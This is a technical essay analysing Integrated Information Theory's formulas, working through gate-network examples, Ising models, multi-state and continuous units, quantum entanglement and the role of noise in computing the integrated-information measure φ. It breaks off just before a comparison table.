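The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, from October 2023, still pins the background for effects. For causes, it averages over the background's possible earlier states, weighted by how likely they are given the present state of the whole substrate, *u*. Grasso and colleagues explain that the background's current state carries information about its previous state, so the average should take that information into account. The two formulas are now:

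effects: pₑ(*e* | *s*) = p(*e* | *s*, *w*)

causes: p꜀(*s* | *c*) = product over the system's units *i* of [ sum over *w′* of p(*sᵢ* | *c*, *w′*) × q(*w′*) ]

Here *sᵢ* is the present state of unit *i*, *w′* is a possible earlier state of the background, and q(*w′*) is its weight:

q(*w′*) = (sum of the entries for *u* in rows where the background is *w′*) / (sum of the whole column for *u*)

To apply the cause formula, a researcher finds the column for the present state in the substrate's full table and adds up the entries separately for each earlier background state. Dividing each sum by the column's total gives the weight for that background state. The researcher then uses these weights to average each unit's response and multiplies the averages together. Mayner and colleagues write the cause and effect rules as a single formula, in which the effect weights give the background's present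 state a probability of 1.

IIT calls this averaging conditional causal marginalization. It uses a simpler version within a complex, when researchers calculate Φ from the causes and effects of smaller groups of units. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) defines that version as making units causally inert by averaging over a uniform distribution of their states. The two versions can give different results even for one connection, such as the one from A to C. If B is a background unit that is off, A completely determines whether C comes on next. If B is inside the complex and the researcher is assessing A alone, the researcher treats B as equally likely to be on or off, and C has a probability of 1/2 of coming on whatever A's state is.

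### The OR–XOR pair in state 100

In state 100, A is on and the other two gates are off. With B pinned off, the OR gate copies C and the XOR gate copies A. These two gates therefore form the mutual-copy circuit from the earlier examples. Their state, 10, always leads to 01 and can only have come from 01. Under the preprint's rule, the circuit's φₛ is 2 ibits.

The published rule leaves the effect side unchanged. On the cause side, the two possible earlier states are 110, where B is on, and 001, where B is off, so B was equally likely to have been on or off.

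We can now calculate each gate's probability of reaching its present state, given that B was equally likely to have been on or off. If C was on, A was certain to come on. If C was off, A would come on only if B was on, so the probability was 1/2. C comes on when A and B differ, so the probability that C is off now is 1/2, regardless of A's earlier state.

| Earlier state (AC) | A is now on | C is now off | Product |
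|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The products add up to 3/2, so the chance level is 3/8. The states 01 and 11 tie as the strongest cause. Each has a selectivity of (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3, and the cause ii is 1/3 × log₂[(1/2) / (3/8)] = 0.14 ibits, compared with 2 ibits when B was pinned.

The pair also fails the test of integration. Replacing the connection from A to C with noise loses 1 ibit on the effect side but nothing on the cause side, because C's probability was already 1/2 whatever A did. This partition therefore has a value of 0, so changing how the calculation treats B has lowered the pair's φₛ from 2 ibits to 0.

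The scores in the published paper's introductory example, which has noisy logistic units *a*, B and C, changed much less. Unit *a* alone scored 0.06 ibits in the preprint and scores 0.04 in the published version, presumably because of the new rule. The pair *a*B is still the complex, and its score is the same in both versions. The score of all three units together is also the same, as expected, since they have no background.

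### A transition that neither background state produces

The table above gives the pair a probability of 1/4 of going from 00 to 10. The real gates can't make that transition. If B is off, 00 leads to 00, and if B is on, it leads to 11. The 1/4 appears because the formula averages over B separately for each gate and then multiplies. Averaging over B once for the pair as a whole would give different results:

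| Earlier state (AC) | Next, if B was off | Next, if B was on | Chance of 10, averaging once | Chance of 10, gate by gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 11 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gate-by-gate method effectively gives A and C separate copies of B, each set randomly and independently. Starting from 00, A comes on if its copy is on, and C stays off if its copy is off. The probability that both happen is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

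IIT's proponents accept this because they want to remove correlations that the background causes. With a single average, A and C would always match after 00, but only because both take input from B. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* justifies the product as a way to eliminate such correlations. Mayner and colleagues add that it preserves conditional independence, which IIT requires.

However, the method can also hide a real connection. In the actual circuit, C copies A if B is off and does the opposite if B is on, so switching A always switches C's next state. Yet the averaged table shows C as independent of A. Averaging once would preserve some of A's influence. If C was off, the chance of reaching 10 would be 0 if A was off and 1/2 if A was on, whereas the gate-by-gate method gives 1/4 for both.

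The method also distorts the list of causes. Only two earlier states of the network could have led to 100, and the pair AC is in state 10 in one and 01 in the other. Under the published rule, 11 ties with 01 as the pair's strongest cause, although no network state with both A and C on leads to 100. The state 10, which could have preceded 100, has a selectivity of only 1/6.

A defender could reply that this calculation concerns the pair's potential causes once its surroundings are inert, and isn't meant to reconstruct history. According to Grasso and colleagues, IIT has a separate framework, called actual causation, for working out what caused what in an observed series of states. But the rule was changed because the background's present state carries information about its past. It seems odd to use that information to set the weights for B and then ignore which earlier states of A and C went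 with which state of B.

For state 101, the old rule picked an impossible cause, but the new rule's results match the two real predecessors, 010 and 011. It gives a probability of 1 that B was on, and it identifies 00 and 01, the pair's states in those predecessors, as equally strong causes of the pair's present state, 11.

### Which gates form the complex?

In the three-gate network in state 100, every single gate scores zero because no gate reads its own output. The pair of A and B also scores zero, because C is off and B will stay off whatever A does.

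The remaining pair is B and C, with A in the background. When A is held on, B copies C and C takes the opposite of B's state, so the preprint's rule gives this pair 2 ibits as well. Under the published rule, A was equally likely to have been on or off, because it was on in 110 and off in 001. C's present state then no longer depends on B's earlier state, and the score drops to zero.

Under the published rule, the whole network has the highest score, 0.415 ibits, so the three gates together form the complex. The preprint's rule gives the same complex for a different reason. The pairs AC and BC tie at 2 ibits and share a gate, so IIT's rule for ties excludes both, and the whole network is then the complex.

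The complex changes after one update, when the network enters 001. Only 100 leads to 001, so B was off before the update, and it is off now. A and C are therefore treated as copying each other, for both causes and effects, and the pair AC has a φₛ of 2 ibits. The whole network scores 0.83 and the other pairs score zero, so AC is the complex. At the next update, the network returns to 100 and all three gates form the complex again.

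This table gives the OR–XOR pair's score in each state that the network can enter:

| Present state (ABC) | B one update earlier | φₛ with B pinned | φₛ under the published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Off | 2 | 2 |
| 001 | Off | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | On or off, equally likely | 2 | 0 |
| 101 | On | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | On | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | Off | 0 | 0 |

The score is zero in the last two rows because B is on now, so A will be on next whatever C does. The table leaves out the states 010 and 011 because no state leads to them. Their columns add up to zero, so the formula for the weights would divide by zero.

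As the system alternates between 100 and 001, B stays off and A and C copy each other at every update, but the pair's score switches between 0 and 2. The difference again comes from the weight that IIT gives to 110, which never occurs in this cycle.

Using B's actual earlier state would keep the pair's score at 2 throughout the cycle. But the score would then depend on the network's history, which is also the problem with using recorded frequencies. IIT therefore can't easily adopt this solution.

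These scores use the 2023 formula because the revised one gives every deterministic circuit a score of zero. But the problem with the background would remain even if the gates made occasional errors, because the weights for B in state 100 would still be close to one half, and averaging would hide most of A's influence on C.

### Large networks in a frozen environment

Small circuits can't show how the treatment of the background matters as a system grows. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, studied this in a kinetic Ising model, a network based on a physicist's model of a magnet. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and all units push one another towards agreement. In an infinitely large network with equal connections, the average activity, *m*, follows a simple rule:

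next *m* = tanh(*J* × *m*)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, and *J* is the strength of the coupling between units. If *J* is below 1, the activity settles at zero, with as many units at +1 as at −1. If *J* is above 1, most units have the same value. At *J* = 1, called the critical point, the network is extremely sensitive to small changes.

Aguilera and Di Paolo used a modified version of IIT 3.0's measure for groups of units. It considers only effects, follows them over many updates, and adds noise to the cut connections at every update. For the whole network, this measure grows without limit near the critical point. They then applied it to part of the network and treated the units outside that part in three ways:

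- When the outside units operated normally, the measure still grew without limit at *J* = 1.
- When they were independent sources of noise, this happened at a higher value of *J*.
- When they were frozen in their present state, the measure was exactly zero at the critical point.

These results follow from the update rule. Near zero activity, tanh is almost a straight line, so each update multiplies a small change in *m* by about *J*. At *J* = 1, changes don't fade, and the effects of noise added at every update keep accumulating. If a quarter of the units are frozen, only the other three quarters can pass a change on, so each update shrinks it to at most three quarters of its size. The accumulated effect can then be at most 1 / (1 − 3/4) = 4 times the effect of one update. If that quarter of the units is random instead, its inputs to the other units cancel out on average, and the multiplier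 becomes 3*J*/4, which reaches 1 when *J* is 4/3.

*Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* (Aguilera, 2019) extended the work to finite networks and included causes. When the system contained three quarters of the units, freezing the rest again removed the unlimited growth and left only a peak above the critical point. Aguilera concludes that a measure of integration has to let the environment respond to the system. If so, the physical substrate of consciousness might sometimes extend beyond the brain into the body and the world.

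That conclusion depends on the assumption that integrated information should stand out at the critical point. Aguilera concedes that critical activity alone wouldn't guarantee maximum integration under IIT 3.0, which concerns causal interactions, not dynamics. IIT's standard calculation also covers only one update. In that single update, freezing the outside units has the same effect on the system as letting them operate normally, because their present state already determines what they contribute. The two treatments differ only over several updates, when unfrozen units have had time to respond.

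The objection is therefore most relevant to the longer updates that an IIT analysis must include in its search for the best grain. Mayner and colleagues handle these by first removing the effects of certain connections outside the system, then extending the table to a sequence of small updates, and only then averaging over the background. This seems to let the background change during a long update, whereas in Aguilera's case it stays frozen. Mayner and colleagues also list background fluctuations as one source of the unpredictability that a system needs under their revised formula. Outside units can then raise a system's score by making its behaviour less certain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are causally inert.

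Aguilera also compared two ways of weighting the network's past states. When the calculation treated them all as equally likely, integration on the cause side was greatest far above the critical point. When it weighted them by how often they occur in the long run, the cause and effect results followed similar curves. The 2023 rule for background units also starts from equally likely past states of the whole substrate, as the example of 110 shows. Aguilera's calculations predate that rule and use a different measure, so they don't show how large the distortion would be under it.

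IIT can consider systems that extend into the environment because its search includes candidates made up of a system and its surroundings. Aguilera and Di Paolo compared such candidates in a network with two regions, an "agent" whose units are connected to one another and an "environment" whose units connect only to the agent. Near the critical point, the ratio of the agent's score to the combined system's score is (2 − *J*꜀²) to *J*꜀², where *J*꜀ is the strength of the coupling between the regions. The agent alone is therefore more integrated when *J*꜀ is below 1, and the combined system is when *J*꜀ is above 1.

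In finite networks, the result can also depend on size. With *J*꜀ at 1.2, Aguilera found that the agent alone was more integrated in networks of 8 or 16 units, but the combined system was more integrated in networks of 64 or 128. Exact IIT calculations are feasible only for small networks, and a small model of a brain region and its surroundings could misplace the border of the complex.

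## Do physical parts respond independently, in discrete states?

When IIT averages over background units, it calculates each unit's response separately and multiplies the results. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* assumes conditional independence, which extends this product rule to the whole substrate. With three two-state units, a row of the table that obeys the rule has only three free numbers, the probabilities that each unit will be on next, while an unrestricted row has seven.

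The rule applies to one definite present state at a time. Kleiner and Tull state it for every probability distribution over present states, which is too strict because it would exclude even two gates that each copy their own state. If those gates are equally likely to start in 00 or 11, they are equally likely to end in 00 or 11, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1/4 for each of the four states. Their final states are correlated only because their starting states were, and the rule holds when the gates start in a definite state, whether 00 or 11.

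### Hidden causes and influence within an update

The rule fails when units share a hidden source of randomness. For example, if two outputs both follow one coin toss, they are always 00 or 11. The rule can also fail when one unit influences another within a single update.

Suppose gate C in the three-gate network reads A's new state instead of A's old one, and A gives the wrong output one time in ten. From 000, A turns on with probability 0.1. C is an XOR gate whose other input, B, is off, so C's new state matches A's. Both gates therefore turn on together with probability 0.1, but the product rule gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

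If A never makes an error, the rule can't be used to detect that the updates are too long, because every deterministic table satisfies it. The table would show C coming on exactly when C was on and B was off, so it would list B and C itself as C's inputs and omit the connection from A. Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*, call the rule equivalent to the absence of instantaneous causation, but this example suggests that the equivalence holds only when there is noise.

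### Adding the coin or shortening the update

If the coin has already landed when the update begins, the researcher can fix the model by adding the coin as a unit, H, which both outputs copy. H's present state then determines each output's next state, so the outputs no longer share any chance variation.

If someone tosses the coin during the update, adding H isn't enough, because H's new state would always match the outputs' new states, and the three units together would still violate the rule. The researcher also has to shorten the update so that the coin lands in one update and the outputs copy it in the next.

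Lengthening the update can undo this repair. If H is tossed afresh at every short update while A and B copy its previous state, each short update satisfies the rule. Over two short updates, however, A and B both copy the toss made halfway through, so they finish in 00 or 11 with equal odds. IIT's search for the grain with the highest score has to include such longer updates.

Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*, attribute violations in ordinary, non-quantum systems to incomplete knowledge or a coarse time scale. They argue that IIT should ignore the resulting correlations because they are not intrinsic to the system. This is reasonable when the coin is outside the system, but less convincing for the long update, because H is then part of the system and a table that ignored the correlation would put A and B in different states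 half the time, although they never differ.

### Independence as part of what a unit is

IIT's proponents build the rule into the theory because causes come before their effects. Gomez and colleagues therefore expect a sufficiently detailed model to contain no causation within an update. An experimenter is also supposed to be able to set and observe each unit separately. If two parts still vary together after the experimenter has included every common cause and shortened the update as far as possible, it is natural to conclude that they are one unit.

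Albantakis, Prentner and Durham describe units as physical causes rather than abstract statistical variables, and use this to explain why the rule works only forwards in time. Units respond independently to a shared past, but their past states aren't independent given an effect they share. In the three-gate network, for example, the state 100 can have come from 110 or from 001, with equal probability. Each gate therefore had a probability of 1/2 of being on in the previous state, and multiplying the gates' probabilities would give 1/8 to each of the eight states, including six that can't lead to 100.

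On this view, a violation always counts against the model rather than the theory. The rule is therefore a requirement that IIT places on models, and finding that acceptable models satisfy it can't confirm it. In practice, merging two parts with two states each can produce a unit with four states, but IIT's current formulas assume that each unit has two.

### What changes when units have more states

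Gomez and colleagues extended the PyPhi software to units with any finite number of states. For example, neuroscientists might want to distinguish low firing, high firing and bursting in a neuron, and biologists often model proteins that have different effects at different concentrations.

The extension was tested on 8,000 random deterministic tables by calculating Φ for one state of each network, using a version of the measure between IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0. Among networks with the same number of units, average Φ was higher when the units had more states. But Φ did not rise steadily with the total number of states, because it also depended on the number of units.

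A table with 16 rows and 16 columns can describe four units with two states each or two units with four states each. Reading some tables both ways gave values of Φ that were correlated but typically different, even though every whole-system transition was the same. To determine Φ, a researcher therefore has to specify how the states divide into units as well as the long form of the transition probability matrix. The extended software requires the number of states of each unit as an input.

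Their biological example was a published model of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and Mdm2, a protein that keeps p53 in check. The model has three units:

- p53 has three levels, 0, 1 and 2. It goes to 2 if there is no active Mdm2 in the cell's nucleus and to 0 if there is.
- Mdm2 in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, comes on only if p53 is at level 2.
- Mdm2 in the nucleus goes off if p53 is at level 1 or 2 and cytoplasmic Mdm2 is off. Otherwise it comes on.

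The middle level matters because it can switch off nuclear Mdm2 without switching on cytoplasmic Mdm2. Under these rules, p53 never moves to level 1 by itself, so finding out what that level does requires an intervention.

Biologists often convert such models into two-state units. The standard method, the Van Ham mapping, replaces p53 with two bits, one that is on at level 1 or above and one that is on only at level 2. The original model has 12 states and the binary version has 16. In four of those 16, the second bit is on and the first is off, which corresponds to no level of p53, so the method leaves their rows of the table blank. Those rows can be filled in 65,536 deterministic ways, and different choices can add different connections.

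Gomez and colleagues compared two newer methods that do fill the rows. One, by Fauré and Kaji, treats the unused combination as a second code for level 1. The other, by Tonello, is designed to preserve the feedback loops of a model whose levels change one step at a time, and it adds connections between the two bits. The researchers analysed the steady state in which only nuclear Mdm2 is active. In the original model and the Fauré–Kaji version, only single units specified causes and effects. In Tonello's version, many groups of units did too, and Φ was higher. Neither version matched the original's Φ.

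They then converted three sets of 100 random networks to binary form. The correlation between original and binary Φ ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 for the Fauré–Kaji method and from 0.15 to 0.24 for Tonello's. Conversion made some networks with a Φ of zero integrated and reduced the Φ of some integrated networks to zero. Both methods were designed to preserve a network's long-run behaviour, and the results show that this isn't enough to preserve its integrated information.

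Modeling a unit with more states can lower Φ. In another example, three neurons excite one another, and each firing has a 20% chance of producing two spikes instead of one. The other neurons respond the same way to one spike as to two. Counting none, one and two spikes as separate states gave a lower Φ than distinguishing only firing from not firing.

Under the 2023 formulas, splitting "on" into dim and bright could raise or lower a loss by changing the chance level. An unpredictable split also reduces selectivity. For example, a unit that stays on or off has an effect ii of 1 ibit in each state. If a researcher divides "on" into one spike (80% of the time) and two spikes (20%), the effect ii falls to 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.533) = 0.47 ibits when the unit has just produced one spike.

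### Three states in two bits

A complete binary table can still break the product rule. Suppose a unit is equally likely to go to any of three states, which a researcher codes as 00, 01 and 10. Each bit is then on with probability 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities for the two bits gives 4/9 for 00 and 2/9 for each of 01 and 10, but the correct probability for each code is 1/3.

| Code | Actual probability | Product of the two bits' probabilities |
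|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 11 | 0 | 1/9 |

The unused code 11 gets a probability of 1/9 because the rule multiplies the two bits' probabilities as if they were independent, even though one bit must be off whenever the other is on. This problem doesn't arise with the original unit, because its three states are alternatives within a single factor of the product.

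Gomez and colleagues conjecture that a suitable binary version always exists if its rules can include randomness. They suggest 00 for level 0, 11 for level 2, and either 01 or 10, with equal probability, for level 1. This coding also breaks the independence rule. In a move to level 1, each bit would be on half the time, so independent bits would produce 00 or 11 half the time. Always using 10 for level 1 avoids that problem but doesn't help when all three levels are equally likely. The two bits' probabilities of being on would then have to add up to 1 and multiply to 1/3, which is impossible because two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 1/4.

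A different coding works, in which the first bit is on only at level 2, and the second bit distinguishes level 0 from level 1 and has no meaning while the first bit is on. For three equally likely levels, the first bit comes on with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. The codes 00 and 01 each have a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and 10 and 11, which both mean level 2, share the remaining 1/3. The same method works for any probabilities of the three levels, so the conjecture seems to be right for a single three-state unit, though not with the suggested coding.

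But the conversion changes the results. Under IIT, the four codes have equal weight, so level 2 gets a weight of 1/2 and the other levels get 1/4 each, instead of 1/3 for all three. The researcher could equally have given the extra code to level 0 or level 1. The bits are also separate units, so a partition can cut between them. Under the 2023 formulas, a three-state unit that keeps its state has a φₛ of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 ibits. If two self-copying bits represent it, the pair has a φₛ of zero and each bit is a complex with 1 ibit, so under IIT the change of notation turns one conscious system into two.

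IIT's proponents can give the same answer as for the seesaw: if nobody can set the two bits separately, there is only one unit. But then the theory needs formulas for units with more than two states. The formulas for ii apply directly. The division by N needs revision because it is based on a maximum loss of 1 ibit per cut connection, and cutting an input with *m* states can lose up to log₂ *m* ibits.

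### Quantities without natural steps

A neuron's membrane potential, a protein's concentration and the voltage on a chip vary continuously. Barrett and colleagues object that IIT can't handle such quantities directly because it weights all states equally. A uniform distribution over a continuous range exists only if the range has hard bounds, and membrane potentials have no precise bounds.

Kleiner and Tull consider the problem less general than it looks, because a uniform distribution exists on any closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. No uniform distribution exists over all positive numbers, so for unbounded quantities they propose averaging over a sufficiently large finite region, using a standard measure such as length.

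The size of the region then affects the score. Suppose a unit comes on whenever a voltage is above −50 millivolts, and the actual voltage makes it certain to come on. If the voltage can range from −100 to 0 millivolts, noise on the input gives the unit a probability of 1/2 of coming on, and the loss is 1 ibit. If the range extends from −100 to +100 millivolts, the probability is 3/4 and the loss drops to 0.415 ibits, although the unit and the actual voltage are the same.

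Even with hard bounds, the choice of distribution is still partly arbitrary. If a protein's concentration ranges from 1 to 100 and its effect starts at 10, a uniform distribution puts about 91% of the weight above the threshold. Biologists often plot concentrations on a logarithmic scale, and a uniform distribution on that scale puts 50% above it. The theory would have to specify which scale is right.

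Under the 2023 formulas, a noiseless unit that keeps its level has an ii of log₂ *m*, where *m* is the number of discrete levels its range is divided into. That is 1 ibit for two levels, 10 for 1,024 and about 20 for a million. The ii grows without limit as the levels get finer, so a search for the grain with the highest score would never end.

Noise can limit how much ii increases when a quantity is divided into more levels. Suppose a quantity always stays within the same eighth of its range but moves randomly inside that eighth. With eight levels, its next level is certain, so the ii is log₂ 8 = 3 ibits. With 16, it is equally likely to be in either of two levels, so the ii is only 1/2 × log₂[(1/2) / (1/16)] = 1.5 ibits. The revised formula of Mayner and colleagues, which also requires the unit to have alternative next states, gives different results.

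| Number of levels | ii, 2023 formula | ii, revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 2023 formula selects eight levels, the finest division at which the noise is invisible. This favours IIT, because the quantity's own behaviour determines the number of levels. Under the revised formula, 16 and 24 levels tie for the highest value, and a noiseless unit scores zero however many levels it has.

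The revised formula, however, has no general upper limit. Mayner and colleagues study systems that go to one particular next state with probability *p* and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. With two states, the highest possible ii is 0.427 ibits, at a *p* of 0.744. With 1,024 states, it is 2 ibits, at a *p* of 1/4, and with a million it is about 2.7. The maximum keeps rising as states are added, but a system can reach it only if it still has a substantial chance of landing on one exact level, however fine the levels are. Ordinary noise spreads the probability over neighbouring levels, as in the table above, so the ii eventually falls.

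### Parts that are entangled

In quantum mechanics, the product rule can fail even if a model leaves nothing out. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a combination of both, called a superposition. Two qubits can be entangled, which means that no pair of separate states can reproduce their joint state. In one such state, called a Bell state, measuring both qubits gives 00 or 11 with equal probability.

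Two outputs that follow a hidden coin would have the same odds. But Bell proved that no shared coin, settled in advance and acting only locally, can account for the results of all the measurements experimenters could choose, so adding a hidden unit of this kind can't make the product rule hold for all of them.

Albantakis, Prentner and Durham extended part of IIT to cover such cases. They calculate how much a set of qubits specifies about a cause or effect, using density matrices, the quantum counterpart of probability distributions. Their method divides the qubits into the smallest groups that have no entanglement between them. It then multiplies the groups' density matrices together but leaves each group intact, so an entangled group counts as one indivisible unit.

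One demonstration of the method uses a controlled-NOT gate, which takes two qubits, A and B, and produces two outputs, C and D. For ordinary inputs of 0 and 1, C copies A, and D is the XOR of A and B. The first calculation tests what B specifies on its own when it is 0. It replaces A with noise. C and D then always agree because both equal A, as in the shared coin example. Multiplying C's and D's probabilities removes this correlation, and the calculation correctly finds that B alone has no effect.

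If A is instead in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, with B still 0, the outputs are in the Bell state. Measuring them would again give 00 or 11, each half the time. Each output looks completely random by itself, so multiplying qubit by qubit would leave no information. The new method evaluates the two outputs jointly. The inputs fully determine their joint state, and the chance level is 1/4, so A and B together specify log₂ 4 = 2 ibits about the pair, although neither input specifies anything alone.

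The method also distinguishes kinds of entanglement among three qubits. In a GHZ state, a superposition of 000 and 111, only the three qubits together constrain their joint state, whereas in a W state, a superposition of 001, 010 and 100, every subset of the qubits does. Standard measures that treat the system only as a whole, or only as separate qubits, would not detect this difference.

Albantakis and her co-authors want to find out whether IIT is compatible with microphysics, and they do not suggest that consciousness depends on entanglement. Their extension shows that IIT's treatment of independence can be adapted, but the adaptation changes what a unit is. Before the gate acts, A and B are two units, and afterwards C and D are one, so the number of units depends on the state. In ordinary circuits, parts that can be set separately also respond independently. An experimenter can still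 act on each entangled qubit separately, but the qubits do not respond independently, so the method counts them as one unit.

The extension covers the causes and effects of groups of qubits but not φₛ, the score for a whole system. It mostly deals with reversible processes, but an AND gate is irreversible because three of its four input combinations produce the same output. A quantum circuit can imitate an AND gate only with extra qubits, which IIT can't simply ignore. Measurement is harder to handle, because infinitely many earlier quantum states could have led to a given result, and Albantakis and colleagues know of no method for assigning probabilities to them.

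They are also unsure whether a qubit remains the same unit from one update to the next. A neuron or a transistor persists while its state changes, so a signal can leave it and later return. If qubits don't persist this way, it is unclear what a feedback loop between them would be. In the classical theory, a system of several units without feedback has a φₛ of zero.

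## Noise, determinism and lost information in hardware

Unlike qubits, the logic gates on a chip clearly remain the same units from one update to the next, and engineers build them to always give the same output for the same inputs. This predictability does not rule out consciousness under IIT's 2023 formulas, which give reliable gates higher scores than noisy ones. The 2025 revision reverses this ranking and gives a perfectly reliable circuit a score of zero.

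A circuit's present state may not be enough to identify its next state or its previous one. Indeterminism means that one state can lead to several next states, for example because a gate sometimes makes errors. Degeneracy means that several states lead to the same next state, so the previous state can't be identified with certainty. This happens even in faultless circuits.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with a network of four units in which each state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. Its intrinsic information (ii) is 4 ibits for causes and for effects, the maximum for four units. They then make one unit, D, respond correctly only 60% of the time. The effect ii drops to 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / (1/16)), or just under 2 ibits, about half its original value, and the cause ii falls by the same amount.

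In another variant, D is reliable but follows the same rule as unit A. Two earlier states now lead to the present one, so each has a selectivity of 1/2, and the cause ii is 1/2 × log₂ 8 = 1.5 ibits. The next state is still certain, but it also has two predecessors. This raises its chance level from 1/16 to 1/8 and lowers the effect ii to 3 ibits.

### Adding errors to the copying pair

The circuit in which gates A and B copy each other has a φₛ of 2 ibits when it works perfectly. Suppose each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε.

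With both gates on, the probability that both stay on is (1 − ε)². Replacing one connection with noise lowers the receiving gate's probability of staying on from 1 − ε to 1/2. Replacing both connections doubles the loss, and the tie rule selects that partition. The score is therefore:

φₛ = 2 × (1 − ε)² × log₂[2 × (1 − ε)]

φₛ is 1.93 ibits at an error rate of 1%, 1.37 at 10%, and 0 at 50%, where the gates' outputs do not depend on their inputs. Errors reduce φₛ because they lower both the probability of the selected state and the amount by which the present state raises that probability above chance.

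By this measure, determinism itself does not count against digital hardware. IIT's proponents who use the 2023 formulas to deny that computers are conscious have to base their argument on how the parts are connected, because making the parts less reliable would only lower the score.

### Gates that lose information about their inputs

Degeneracy is a more common limitation in ordinary logic. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four input combinations. An output of 1 means that both inputs were on, which is 2 bits of information, while an output of 0 rules out only one combination, which is 0.415 bits. If all four combinations are equally likely, the output carries an average of 0.81 bits about the inputs, so more than half of the 2 bits are lost.

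A circuit can contain such gates without being degenerate as a whole. Suppose A copies B, and B becomes the XOR of A and its own old state. The state AB = 00 then stays at 00, while 10 leads to 01, 01 to 11, and 11 back to 10. The XOR gate alone loses a bit, but that bit can be recovered using A's new state. If B is an AND gate instead, both 00 and 10 lead to 00, so the circuit's new state isn't enough to determine which of them preceded it.

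The three-gate network is degenerate in this sense because it can enter only six of its eight states. Two states lead to 100, so when the network is in 100, its cause ii is a third of its effect ii. In 001, which has a single predecessor, the two are equal. Degeneracy therefore reduces a circuit's cause ii by an amount that depends on its present state.

### Effective information

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who completed a doctorate in Tononi's group, worked with Albantakis and Tononi on a measure that combines both kinds of loss. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, includes their 2013 paper on the subject. Effective information is the average number of bits that a system's present state gives about its next state when an experimenter sets the system to all of its *N* states equally often. It depends on two coefficients, each between 0 and 1:

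determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state, given the present state) / log₂ *N*

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the next state when all present states are equally likely) / log₂ *N*

effective information = log₂ *N* × (determinism − degeneracy)

| Circuit | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates copy each other without errors | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same gates with 10% errors | 0.53 | 0 | 1.06 |
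| Two gates turn on or off at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two gates always turn off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The three-gate network | 1 | 0.17 | 2.5 |

Every state of the random circuit has several possible causes, but the circuit's degeneracy is 0 because Hoel's coefficient leaves out overlap that comes from noise alone. Marshall and colleagues use the term more broadly, calling any state with several possible causes degenerate.

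Effective information can't replace φₛ. Two gates that each copy their own state also have 2 bits of effective information, although they don't interact and their φₛ as a pair is 0. Effective information also averages over all states, whereas IIT evaluates a system in its current state.

### How larger units remove noise

Hoel and his colleagues found that a coarser description of a system can have more effective information than a finer one. In one example, four noisy AND gates have 1.15 bits of effective information out of a possible 4. They group the gates into two pairs and count a pair as on only if both its gates are on. The two pairs have 1.55 bits out of a possible 2.

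Grouping the gates into pairs helps because many errors don't change the pair's state. If a gate turns on by mistake and its pair goes from 00 to 10, the pair still counts as off. Determinism rises from 0.34 to 0.78, which outweighs the smaller number of states.

Grouping can also remove degeneracy. In another example, six faultless AND gates have 2.43 bits. Grouped in pairs, they form three larger units that copy one another in a ring and have the full 3 bits.

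In this example, the whole gain comes from changing the weights of the states. When all settings of the gates are equally likely, a pair is on a quarter of the time. At the coarser level, the researcher sets each pair on half the time, because effective information gives equal weight to the larger units' states. If each pair were still on a quarter of the time, the coarser description would have 2.43 bits, the same as the finer one. Hoel and his co-authors say they change the weights deliberately, to test the alternatives available at each level. Someone who doubts that equal weights are a fact about the system has reason to doubt the gain too.

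*Consilience in Causation* finds that larger scales can also score higher than smaller ones under more than a dozen other measures of causation. Hoel has since changed the theory. In *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), he acknowledges criticism of the uniform distribution and says that the 2013 theory was incomplete because it picked out a single scale. His new version includes every scale that contributes causally, so a computer's circuits, machine code and operating system might all count. IIT's exclusion postulate doesn't allow this because it requires one definite grain.

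Digital electronics relies on similar grouping. The voltage on a wire fluctuates, but every voltage in one range counts as 1 and every voltage in another counts as 0, so the description omits small fluctuations. By the 2013 measure, this grouping should usually strengthen the causal relationships in a circuit, but under IIT's revised formula it can remove something a conscious system needs.

### Why the revised formula requires some noise

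In October 2025, Mayner and colleagues argued that IIT's earlier formulas had left out the requirement that a system leave several next states possible as well as favour one of them. Their example is a single gate that perfectly copies its own state and is currently on. An experimenter can switch it off and see that it stays off. Left alone, however, the gate will always be on, so they say "there is no difference to be made" from the gate's own perspective.

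Intrinsic differentiation, which limits φₛ under the revised formula, measures how far a circuit's present state leaves its next state open. A perfectly deterministic circuit leaves nothing open, so its φₛ is zero. A completely random circuit also has a φₛ of zero, because its present state doesn't favour any next state.

For the copying pair, the limit is −2 × log₂(1 − ε). For the three-gate network in state 100, it is −3 × log₂(1 − ε), if every gate has the same error rate. This table compares the two formulas for the whole of each circuit:

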